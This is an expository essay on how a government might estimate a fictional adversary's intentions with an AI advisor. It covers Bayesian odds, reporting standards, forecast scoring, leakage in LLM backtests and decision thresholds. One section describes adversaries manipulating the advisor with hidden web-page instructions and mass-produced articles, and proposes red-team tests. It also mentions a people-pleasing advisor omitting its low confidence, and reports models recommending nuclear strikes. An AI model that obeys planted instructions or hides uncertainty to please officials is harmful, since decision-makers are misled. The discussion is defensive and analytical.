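The harvest truces halve the odds that the Front is irreconcilable. They are limited evidence, because an irreconcilable movement can also keep a truce to rest or to feed its people, and little is at stake in a harvest truce. They still count because the Front kept two of them when it could easily have taken ground while the nearest Ledrian brigade was away.

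The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation. An advisor cannot take them directly from settlement rates in past wars, because movements that fear betrayal also fail to settle. The evidence multiplies the odds by 3.6 whatever they are, so the answer depends heavily on the starting odds.

| Starting chance | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance after the evidence | 16% | 29% | 55% | 71% | 78% |

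The advisor also has to remember which movements it used to set the starting odds. If it looked only at movements with charters like the Front's, the 25 percent already accounts for the vow, and multiplying by 1.2 would count it twice. Without that multiplication, the final probability is 50 percent.

An advisor should not set any likelihood to zero. If it were certain that an irreconcilable movement would never keep a truce, and one harvest passed without fighting, it would conclude that there was no chance the movement was irreconcilable. As Schweitzer points out, no later evidence could raise that probability above zero.

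### What the other 45 percent contains

"Not irreconcilable" covers four different situations, and a minister needs to know which is most likely. Suppose the advisor starts by considering the four equally likely, and that the Front would be just as likely to make the vow and keep the truces in any one of them as in any other. The documents and the rejected offer then make some of the situations more likely than others.

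| Main obstacle to a settlement | Starting chance | Would produce such documents | Would reject this offer | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Front is irreconcilable | 25% | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Its members hold the land sacred | 19% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| It fears betrayal | 19% | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Its leader is trapped by old promises | 19% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| It is posturing | 19% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

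If the Front would settle at all, the obstacle is probably the sacred claim or the fear of betrayal, and a higher price would help with neither. More than one obstacle can exist at once, so the table lists each case under the one that matters most. Both columns of chances add up to 101 because of rounding.

The table also shows how much the strength of a refusal as evidence depends on the offer. Suppose Ledria had offered the valley and the port but no apology or foreign troops, and a Front with a sacred claim or a fear of betrayal would have refused those terms 90 percent of the time. The ratio for the refusal would then be 1.3 instead of 3, and the final probability that the Front is irreconcilable would be 35 percent. An advisor therefore can't use a refusal as evidence if it knows only that the offer was generous.

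Zlotnick describes the same problem in warnings of war. If a large country has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops towards it, the only believable alternative to invasion may be extreme pressure that stops just short of it. Troops would move to the border in that case too, so the ratio is close to one. Analysts who compare invasion with a vague "no invasion" can easily miss this and treat the movement as strong evidence of invasion.

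### Overlapping, outdated and missing evidence

Suppose the defector brought three sets of minutes, and a secretary had copied the key passage in all of them from one speech. An advisor that multiplied the odds by 2 for each set would multiply them by 8 in total. The odds would rise to 4.8 to 1 and the chance to 83 percent, based on one speech. Schweitzer's analysts had instructions to rate only one of any two overlapping items. A language model that searches the web is especially likely to count the same evidence more than once, because it may find forty articles that all quote the same rally. It should trace each item to its origin before giving it a ratio.

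Some overlap is harder to see. Taken alone, the rejected offer would have a ratio of 3.6, since the four kinds of negotiable Front would refuse it 25 percent of the time on average. But the documents have already made posturing unlikely, and a posturing Front was the most likely to accept. Among the remaining possibilities, the average chance of refusal is 30 percent, so the first table uses a ratio of 3. An advisor that rated every item separately and multiplied the ratios would report 59 percent instead of 55.

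Evidence also loses value with age. If the minutes date from before the present leader took over, they describe a previous leader's intentions. Some events can change what an adversary does without being evidence of what it already intended. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warnings would stop the missiles, but a mechanical analyst might have raised the odds that missiles were coming because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if they were. If Ledria threatens to bomb the hills, the advisor should ask how the threat will change what the Front does, since the threat is not evidence of what the Front already wanted.

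Nobody sends a report when nothing happens, so an advisor can overlook what has not happened. To correct for this, Schweitzer added a question to the list about how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* these events would have occurred. In the Front's case, the advisor should ask whether leaders who were willing to settle would have begun telling their followers so by now.

### How to report the estimate

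ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for American intelligence reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive divides probabilities into seven bands and gives each a fixed phrase.

| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance |
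| 55–80% | likely |
| 80–95% | very likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain |

The unrounded estimate for the Front is 54.5 percent, which is a "roughly even chance". If the vow's ratio were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the estimate would be 56.5 percent, which is "likely". A minister might react differently to the two phrases, even though only a small change in an invented number separates them. The advisor should therefore give the figure and the range as well as the phrase.

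The directive distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment, and forbids stating both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is very probable, or that good sources suggest it is somewhat probable. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. Since 2007 the directive has required agencies to explain the basis for their confidence.

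It also asks analysts to state their assumptions, assess the alternatives, acknowledge contrary evidence and name the observations that would change their judgment. The advisor's report on the Front might read:

- There is a roughly even chance, about 55 percent, that over the next five years the Front would reject every settlement Ledria could accept. Reasonable starting assumptions give anything from 16 to 71 percent.
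- Our confidence in this judgment is low. The private documents come from one defector, and no data exist from which to measure the ratios.
- The strongest contrary evidence is that the Front kept truces when it could have gained by breaking them. Without that evidence, the estimate would be 71 percent.
- We assume that the messenger told the leader about the foreign troops. If he did not, the estimate falls to about 43 percent, and fear of betrayal becomes a much more likely explanation.
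- If the Front let observers watch it move its long-range rockets away from the border, we would lower the estimate to about 20 percent. If it refused the same offer again after its patron had stopped sending weapons, we would raise it to about 65 percent.

An advisor trained to please might leave out the second line because it could worry a minister who wanted a firm answer. ODNI is equally strict that analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an advisor that replied only that the Front's intentions were uncertain would also fail the standard.

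### How to score an advisor

Ledria should test the advisor before relying on it. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose the advisor gives an 80 percent chance that the Front will renew the harvest truce. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the Front renews it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

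The advisor cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. If it believes the chance is 30 percent and reports 30 percent, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports zero to sound decisive, its expected score worsens to 0.30.

The Brier score also reflects how well an advisor distinguishes movements that will settle from those that will not, which calibration does not measure. Suppose three of ten movements later settle. An advisor that gives every movement a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but its forecasts do not help the minister choose which movements to approach. Another advisor gives 70 percent to the three that settle and 20 percent to the seven that do not. It is less well calibrated, because all of the movements it put at 70 percent settled and none of those it put at 20 percent did, but it gets a better score of 0.055 and is far more useful to the minister.

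If many questions in a test depend on the same event, a model that gambles on the outcome can outscore one that gives its honest probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test about American politics written before a close election. A model that answers every question as if one candidate will win has an even chance of an excellent score. Fifty questions about the Front might all depend on whether war breaks out in the spring, so a test should cover many separate conflicts. It should also put each question to the model several times, since Jensen and colleagues found that one run cannot characterise a model.

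### Why famous cases make poor tests

If the advisor is given Rumbold's despatch and asked what Hitler will do next, its answer can draw on information about the Second World War in its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data contain accounts written long after an event as well as reports from the time, so a model learns the event and its consequences together. Telling the model to answer as if it were 1933 does not solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably separate what they learned about the period before the cutoff from what they learned about later events.

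Even a faint memory can distort the score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40 percent chance to something that did happen, for a score of 0.36. If a vague memory pulls its forecast halfway to the truth, it says 70 percent and its score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would produce. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result, assuming that memory always pulls a forecast towards the truth. On the same assumption, the paper shows that the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that many writers later covered. Gorbachev's reforms and the 1973 attack on Israel are both outcomes of this kind, and a tester would want to include them.

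The usual way to check whether a model has already seen the answers is to compare its scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came too late for any of them to have seen. The check still wrongly flagged four of the five. Those models scored higher on the earlier questions because their training data legitimately included more information about the period just before those questions.

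The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks whether a movement will make peace before 2040. If the tester already knows the answer, the movement must have made peace, since otherwise the question would still be open. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in several published tests. Letting the advisor search old news also exposes it to information about later events. When the same researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after late 2018, the results still featured the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic.

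An easy way to test whether a model remembers the outcome is to withhold the file, give the model only the names and the date, and ask for a forecast. If it answers confidently, it is probably relying on memory. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) recommends this kind of test for economic forecasts, along with a comparison against models that cannot have learned the outcome.

### Disguised cases, old models and new files

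A tester can disguise a real case, as *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) did for five events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. The researchers replaced every name and shifted all the dates in each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. They then had three other models try to identify each event, and changed more details if any of them came close. Restoring the real names and dates improved the tested models' probability scores by only one point out of 100 on average, so memory had contributed little to their forecasts.

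The results also show why one conflict is not enough to compare models. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi-K2.5 by 21 points at dating the events of an American tariff dispute, but scored slightly lower than Kimi-K2.5 on the Iranian conflict.

Famous adversaries are harder to disguise. Hitler, for example, is recognisable under any name if the file describes a failed putsch, a manifesto written in prison and a later chancellorship. Changing enough details to prevent recognition may remove evidence that a good analyst would use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly better from original texts than from disguised ones, and that memory did not explain the difference. The same could happen with the Front, since hiding its religion, its patron and the shape of its border would make it harder to choose comparable cases.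 Human analysts should therefore work from the same disguised file as the AI advisor, so that the tester can compare their judgements on the same evidence.

Another approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the event. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on text from 1700 to 1913, and they describe another family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. One of those could be given Rumbold's despatch without having been trained on text about the war. Keeping out later information is difficult, though. A third model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained only on text up to 1999, which should contain nothing about how Savimbi's war in Angola ended.

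These models are much weaker than the ones a ministry would use, so their forecasts reveal little about how good Ledria's advisor is. They are more useful as a baseline for estimating how much of a modern model's success comes from memory, though Zhang and Stadie warn that too weak a baseline can make that share look larger than it is.

Newly released files could test judgments about intentions more directly. A model's training data includes how a conflict ended, but not what is in a cabinet's unopened minutes. Before an archive opens, a tester could ask the advisor what terms the leaders had privately been willing to accept, seal the answers, and score them once historians have read the papers. The interviews with Soviet officials in the 1990s would have made a good test, because they concerned what the leadership had feared and wanted. The tester has to act quickly, since the files will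 soon be in the next model's training data. Archives can also mislead, especially if officials destroyed the most embarrassing papers.

### Live forecasts and "what if" questions

Paleka and colleagues call forecasts of events that have not happened yet the gold standard, and AI systems now do very well at them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a forecasting company with an interest in the matter, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that many questions concern weather, sport and finance. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a separate live tournament,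 where ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Ledria mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as whether the Front would sign if Ledria offered foreign troops. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best humans.

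Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister, because offers, like attempts at mediation, tend to come when peace is already likely. They may precede a settlement without causing it. To measure cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute is using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Ledria's testers could do something similar by simulating movements and choosing each one's secret aims. They would make an irreconcilable movement and a frightened one behave identically in public, then see which questions the advisor asked to tell them apart. Poor results would be a clear warning, though good results in a game would not guarantee good results with real people.

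Live tests are also slow. Zlotnick pointed out that next week usually looks much like this week, so a test needs a great many forecasts to include the few surprises that matter most.

### When history never supplies the answer

Historians still disagree about whether Arafat had given up his aim or only his method. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that such questions are inherently hard to settle in foreign policy, because leaders keep some preferences private and misrepresent others, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. They screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy work.

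A tester would do better to ask a dozen historians with different views, and score the advisor's probabilities only on cases where nearly all of them agree. If the tester simply labelled Arafat "negotiable", the score would measure whether the advisor agreed with the tester. Disputed cases can still test how the advisor reasons. The tester could give it the same file twice and change one fact, so that the movement keeps its truces in one version and breaks them in the other. Even if nobody knows the right probability of a compromise, it should be lower when the movement breaks its truces. If the advisor's estimate barely changes, or changes when the tester only rewords the question, the advisor is not using the evidence properly.

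Testers can also judge the explanations that an advisor thinks of. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from finished research papers, accident reports and financial analyses, then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Since several answers could be good, a judge compared the models' lists in pairs. The lists from the three best models ranked above the hypotheses in the original experts' reports. The judge was a language model, but its rankings agreed well with those of human experts. An intelligence agency could run the same test on its old assessments to learn whether the advisor considers fear of betrayal before anyone mentions it, which the ACH trial with the four tribes could not test.

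### Adversaries who write for the machine

All of these tests assume that the adversary is not trying to fool the advisor. Once the Front learns that Ledria uses an AI advisor, it can write for a model that reads everything it is given. It might publish hundreds of moderate-sounding articles under different names, or hide instructions to the model in a web page. If Ledria uses a commercial model, the Front can buy access to the same one and rewrite a speech until the model's estimate falls. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments rely on so few models that an opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it, and that allies who share a supplier may all make the same mistake at once.

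The theory of costly signals suggests a defence. Before giving any item a ratio, the advisor should estimate how much the Front would have to spend or give up to produce that item if it were false. Hundreds of articles now take almost no effort because a language model can write them, so the advisor should give them a ratio close to one, however persuasive they are. Moving the long-range rockets back from the border still requires as much sacrifice as it did before language models.

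Ledria can also measure how easily others could manipulate its advisor by giving a team of its own officials a month to move the estimate as far as they can with twenty forged documents. If they lower it from 55 to 20 percent with press releases alone, the Front could too, and Ledria should stop letting the advisor read the open web unsupervised. If they succeed only by forging minutes from the Front's private meetings, Ledria's officers need to authenticate any such minutes.

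## What to advise when the doubt remains

Even if nobody has fooled Ledria's advisor, it may still estimate a 55 percent chance that the Upland Front is irreconcilable. The prime minister cannot decide what to do from that figure alone, because two ministers can accept it and still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

### The decision threshold

Let *a* be the extra harm from confronting a Front that would have settled, and *b* the extra harm from settling with a Front that is irreconcilable, each compared with the right policy. If *p* is the chance that the Front is irreconcilable, the expected extra harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from confronting it and *p* × *b* from settling. Confrontation does less expected harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

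Ledria's finance minister mostly fears a needless war, and the defence minister mostly fears giving up the valley to an enemy who will attack from it, so they draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of 55 percent.

| | *a* | *b* | Threshold | Expected cost of confronting | Expected cost of settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | 60 | 40 | 60% | 27 | **22** |
| Defence minister | 40 | 60 | 40% | **18** | 33 |

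Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the threshold, so nobody has to assign a value to a lost village. The advisor can ask the prime minister how sure they would need to be before choosing confrontation. An answer of 75 percent means they consider a needless war three times as bad as a betrayed peace.

The threshold also shows whether a better estimate would help. The advisor's reasonable assumptions produced estimates from 16 to 71 percent, and both ministers' thresholds fall inside that range, so a better estimate could change either minister's decision. If the prime minister's threshold were 90 percent, none of those estimates would justify confrontation, and the staff could stop arguing about the starting odds.

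### Why officials should supply the values

Facts about the Front cannot determine how many Ledrian soldiers' lives are worth risking to spare hill civilians, or how much a safer border in twenty years is worth today. Ministers, unlike a language model, answer to the public for those judgments. Pozniak and Sania similarly call defining success in foreign policy "partly a political act".

If officials have not told a model how they value the outcomes, it will still have to weigh them itself. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* shows how unstable that weighting can be. In one scenario, the model's side was already winning and its opponent could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The prompt never mentioned civilians or morality, but the Japanese answers often discussed the moral consequences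 of a launch. The facts were the same in both languages, so the difference probably lay in how much weight the model gave to lives. GPT-5.2 was much more consistent, but only because it launched in almost every run. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, so these rates may not carry over to real advice.

Models from different companies also disagree. Jensen and colleagues found that, on the same escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Some of that gap may come from different predictions about what would work, but some may come from different values. If a ministry lets the model set the values, its choice of supplier may therefore determine them.

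Ledria could try to find out which factors most affect its advisor's recommendations. *The Prompt War* (2025) gives a model many versions of the same proposal for a military intervention, varying seven features, including the chance of victory, domestic support and casualties. The pattern of answers shows which features most affect the advice. Ministers could also answer the same questions themselves, and the results might surprise them.

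Officials' values can be bad too. A minister who faces an election in the spring may ignore losses that would come after it. The advisor can help by openly asking whose losses the numbers leave out, which is better than answering for the minister. Even asking has some influence, though. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* warns officials that a chatbot can affect whose interests they treat as most important.

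### Why two options are too few

The threshold assumes that Ledria must either confront the Front or settle with it. Suppose Ledria can also strengthen its defences and keep talking. This third option is 10 worse than confrontation if the Front is irreconcilable, and 15 worse than an immediate settlement if the Front would settle. With a 55 percent chance that the Front is irreconcilable, the expected loss is about 12, which is lower than either minister's loss for confronting or settling.

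The ministers can therefore agree on a policy even if they disagree about which mistake is worse. With these numbers, defending and talking has the lowest expected loss for both of them whenever the chance that the Front is irreconcilable is between 33 and 71 percent.

A middle course is not always better. If Ledria's build-up frightened the Front into leaving the talks, the middle course might lead to a loss of 30 in either case, and the finance minister would be right to think it the worst of the three policies. Ledria should therefore choose a mixed policy that suits the most likely explanations of the Front's refusal, four of which are worth comparing.

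| If the Front… | Defence with talks | An offer that Ledria can withdraw | Verified steps | Outside guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is posturing | Shows that threats will not pay | Best choice, since delay costs the Front something | Works, but slowly | Seldom necessary |
| has a trapped leader | Works if the talks are secret | Harmful if the deadline is public | Best choice, since followers have time to adjust | Gives the leader an argument to use at home |
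| holds the land sacred | Keeps the peace during the search for acceptable words | Insulting if it puts a price on the claim | Can start with an apology or acknowledgement | Does not address the claim |
| fears betrayal | Works only if the defences look defensive | Makes Ledria seem unreliable | Works if each step leaves both sides safe | Best choice |
| is irreconcilable | Best choice | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if Ledria can reverse each step | Helps only if the troops will fight |

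Defence with talks is the safest choice when the advisor cannot tell which explanation is correct, because it does some good under each of them. It works best with defences that a frightened Front could not mistake for an invasion force.

Ledria can take back some offers more easily than others. It can close the port to hill traders in a day, but it would have to fight to recover the valley, and it can never really withdraw an apology.

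Dividing an agreement into steps reduces what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose Ledria returns the valley in five parts, each worth 6 to the Front. If the Front takes the first part and then breaks its word, it gains 6 but loses the other 24. After the fifth part, it has no further transfers to lose. The last step should therefore be an ongoing benefit, such as port access that continues only while inspectors can count the rockets. Verification matters at every step, because Ledria cannot punish cheating it does not detect.

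Outside guarantees are the best answer to a fear of betrayal, but they depend on the guarantor staying. Foreign governments sometimes threaten to bring their troops home if the two sides misbehave. According to Stedman, this threat works only if the target would see the troops' departure as a punishment, the guarantor can convincingly appear not to care whether the war ends, and all the parties want a settlement and are equally at fault. The Front's hardliners might want the troops gone, as Rwanda's extremists did. A guarantor that wants to protect a peace from them should promise to stay through the first violations and be as ready to stop a Ledrian brigade as a Front one.

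### When a test offer is worth its cost

A test offer screens an adversary by its reply. For example, Ledria could open its port for six months if the Front moves its long-range rockets away from the border while foreign observers watch. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such gestures reassure only if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Moving the rockets probably meets this condition, since they are worth more to a Front that will never compromise than to one that would.

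Suppose a Front that would settle has a 50 percent chance of accepting the test, and an irreconcilable Front has a 10 percent chance. Ledria then has a 28 percent chance of getting a yes. A yes would lower the estimated probability that the Front is irreconcilable from 55 to 20 percent, while a no would raise it only to 69 percent.

With the finance minister's costs, Ledria should settle after a yes and keep defending and talking after a no. The test lowers Ledria's expected cost from 12.3 to 10.5, so it is worth making if it costs less than about 1.7. For the defence minister, who loses more if a yes turns out to be false, the test is worth only about 0.6. The test has value only because a yes would change the policy, since a no would leave it unchanged. If neither answer would change what Ledria does, the test is not worth making.

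The sum leaves out what Ledria might learn from how the Front refuses. An envoy who turns down the offer but asks which countries would send the observers is probably worried about betrayal.

A test offer can mislead if irreconcilable Fronts expect accepting it to win them the valley. Four in ten of them might then accept, rather than one in ten, and acceptance would lower the estimated chance that the Front is irreconcilable only to 49 percent. Ledria could keep quiet about what comes next, but a frightened Front may then refuse to move its rockets. Making the next step small as well would be better.

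Ministers may also misread the adversary's answer, especially when they discuss it together. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign-policy experiment in which groups at first judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their judgments less when they received new information. A cabinet that did the same could dismiss the adversary's yes as a trick. Before the offer, each minister should write down what a yes and a no would mean, so that the others can hold them to it.

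Both sides should also see the same evidence. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) presents models of conflict in which the two sides eventually cooperate despite public misperceptions, but private ones can trap them in conflict. If Ledria's drone miscounts the rockets and Ledria retaliates without explanation, the Front sees only an unprovoked attack. A joint team of observers would also make mistakes, but both sides would know what it had reported.

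The worst test offers make the opponent stronger. The Front's original leaders had a 40 percent chance of winning a war with their patron's weapons, but they still preferred to settle for the valley, which was worth 30 to them. Suppose Ledria's test had included a ridge that raised their chance to 55 percent. War would then have been worth 35, and they would have refused the valley. Ledria would have wrongly concluded that they had never wanted to settle, when they refused only because the ridge had improved their chances. Trade, prisoners and medical supplies usually make safer tests than high ground.

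### How policy can change the adversary

Confrontation can also turn an actor who would negotiate into an irreconcilable one. If Ledria bombs the hill province, the survivors may choose a leader who will never sign an agreement to replace one who would have. Hostile acts by each side tend to provoke more from the other, a process that course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call a spiral. Sometimes a state starts a spiral because it exaggerates the other side's hostility, and a good advisor might correct that error. But a more accurate estimate will not stop a spiral that comes from the security dilemma.

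Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1991 shows how an opponent can close off a leader's retreat. The National Research Council's *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014) lists four occasions when he had reversed course, including his release of foreign hostages during the same crisis. He had done so only when he could keep both his power and his dignity. This time, President George H. W. Bush declared that there would be "no face saving", and an American general revealed plans to kill him. According to the report, Saddam could reasonably have thought he had no way out. But he also expected American voters to turn against the war once casualties mounted, so he might have refused even a dignified exit.

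Ledria can include this danger in *a*. Suppose the defence minister comes to believe that an attack would bring hardliners to power in a Front that would have settled, and raises *a* from 40 to 75. The threshold rises from 40 to 56 percent, so an estimate of 55 percent no longer justifies confrontation. The advisor should also record its estimate before any attack, because the Front's fury afterwards would be weak evidence of whether it could have been persuaded before.

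Talks carry the opposite risk, since an irreconcilable Front could use them to train and rearm. If the finance minister raises *b* from 40 to 75 to allow for this, the threshold falls from 60 to 44 percent, and confrontation becomes cheaper than settling.

The danger of the delay depends on who gains more from it, as it did for Britain after Munich. In 1998 Colombia's president, Andrés Pastrana, withdrew his troops from an area about the size of Switzerland to start talks with the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla movement. The guerrillas used the area to train fighters and hold hostages, and the talks collapsed in February 2002. Many Colombians concluded that the FARC had never wanted peace. But the army had also used those years to rebuild with a great deal of American money, and it gained more from the delay than the guerrillas did. A much weaker FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016. UN observers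 collected almost 9,000 of its weapons the following year, though some of its fighters later returned to war.

Ledria should therefore compare the two sides' strength every month while it talks. If its air defences are improving faster than the Front's rockets, it can keep negotiating for a long time even if the Front is stalling. If the Front is gaining, Ledria needs a freeze on new rockets as a condition of further talks.

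### Whether an AI advisor should recommend a course

An AI advisor could give only the probability and the expected losses, or it could also recommend a policy. The argument against recommending one is that a recommendation mixes evidence with values, and busy officials may adopt it without checking either. Responsibility for a war also becomes harder to assign if a minister can blame the AI.

But an advisor that leaves out the recommendation can still steer a minister through its choice of options and evidence. A stated recommendation is easy to challenge and may lead to better decisions. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 medical providers to make quick decisions about injured children in simulated cases. Those who saw a summary of the information and a recommendation did better than they did with no AI, even though some recommendations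 were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference. However, the experiment was small and found no significant difference between the two kinds of help.

People in the same experiment often follow bad advice and ignore good advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles difficult questions about food aid. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent correctly, and those with an almost perfect one answered 76 percent correctly. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds, and caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hardest questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

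Military training may help with the first problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier nine-country survey.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all the trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
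| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all the trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to be misled, but no better at accepting good advice. They may have rejected some of it because they were confident in their own answers rather than because they distrusted AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier survey, found that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much, which could describe many ministers.

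Senior officers say they are cautious about AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when humans kept some control. However, the survey measured attitudes rather than behavior, and its scenarios described military technology in a large war, not advice to a government about an enemy's aims.

This is limited evidence about the Ledrian question. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and a food-aid question has a correct answer, so people can learn when to trust the machine. Officials may never find out whether the advice about the Front was right, so they are probably more likely to judge it by whether it fits what they already think. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports that people overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed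 advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A minister who thinks hill people are fanatics might accept a hawkish recommendation at once and send a conciliatory one back for more work.

Some evidence counts against that fear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, and AI advice on average moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and offered more arguments for their side. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Still, a stubborn minority may not have moved, and a defence minister with a public position on the Front has more reason to be stubborn than a volunteer in an experiment.

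The form of the advice matters too. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common biases, including the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been put into it. AI advice could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice. Showing more of the AI's reasoning can have a drawback. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust it more, but also made them use less of what only they knew. In Ledria, such knowledge could be an envoy's memory of how the Front's leader reacted to a photograph of the valley.

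Instead of recommending one possibility, an advisor can give evidence for and against each, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. It can also require people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that this can make people less willing to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong, so it is better suited to questions on which the advisor has no proven record than to those on which it is nearly always right.

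The best compromise for Ledria is a conditional recommendation. The prime minister and the two ministers first write down their own estimates, their thresholds and anything they know that is not in the file. The advisor then replies that at 55 percent, settling is better than confrontation by the finance minister's values and worse by the defence minister's, but both should prefer defending and talking if they accept its estimate of the cost. It adds that the defence minister should reconsider above 71 percent and the finance minister above 82 percent. If a minister rejects the advice, the others can see whether they disagree about the Front, the cost of the policy or which mistake would be worse.
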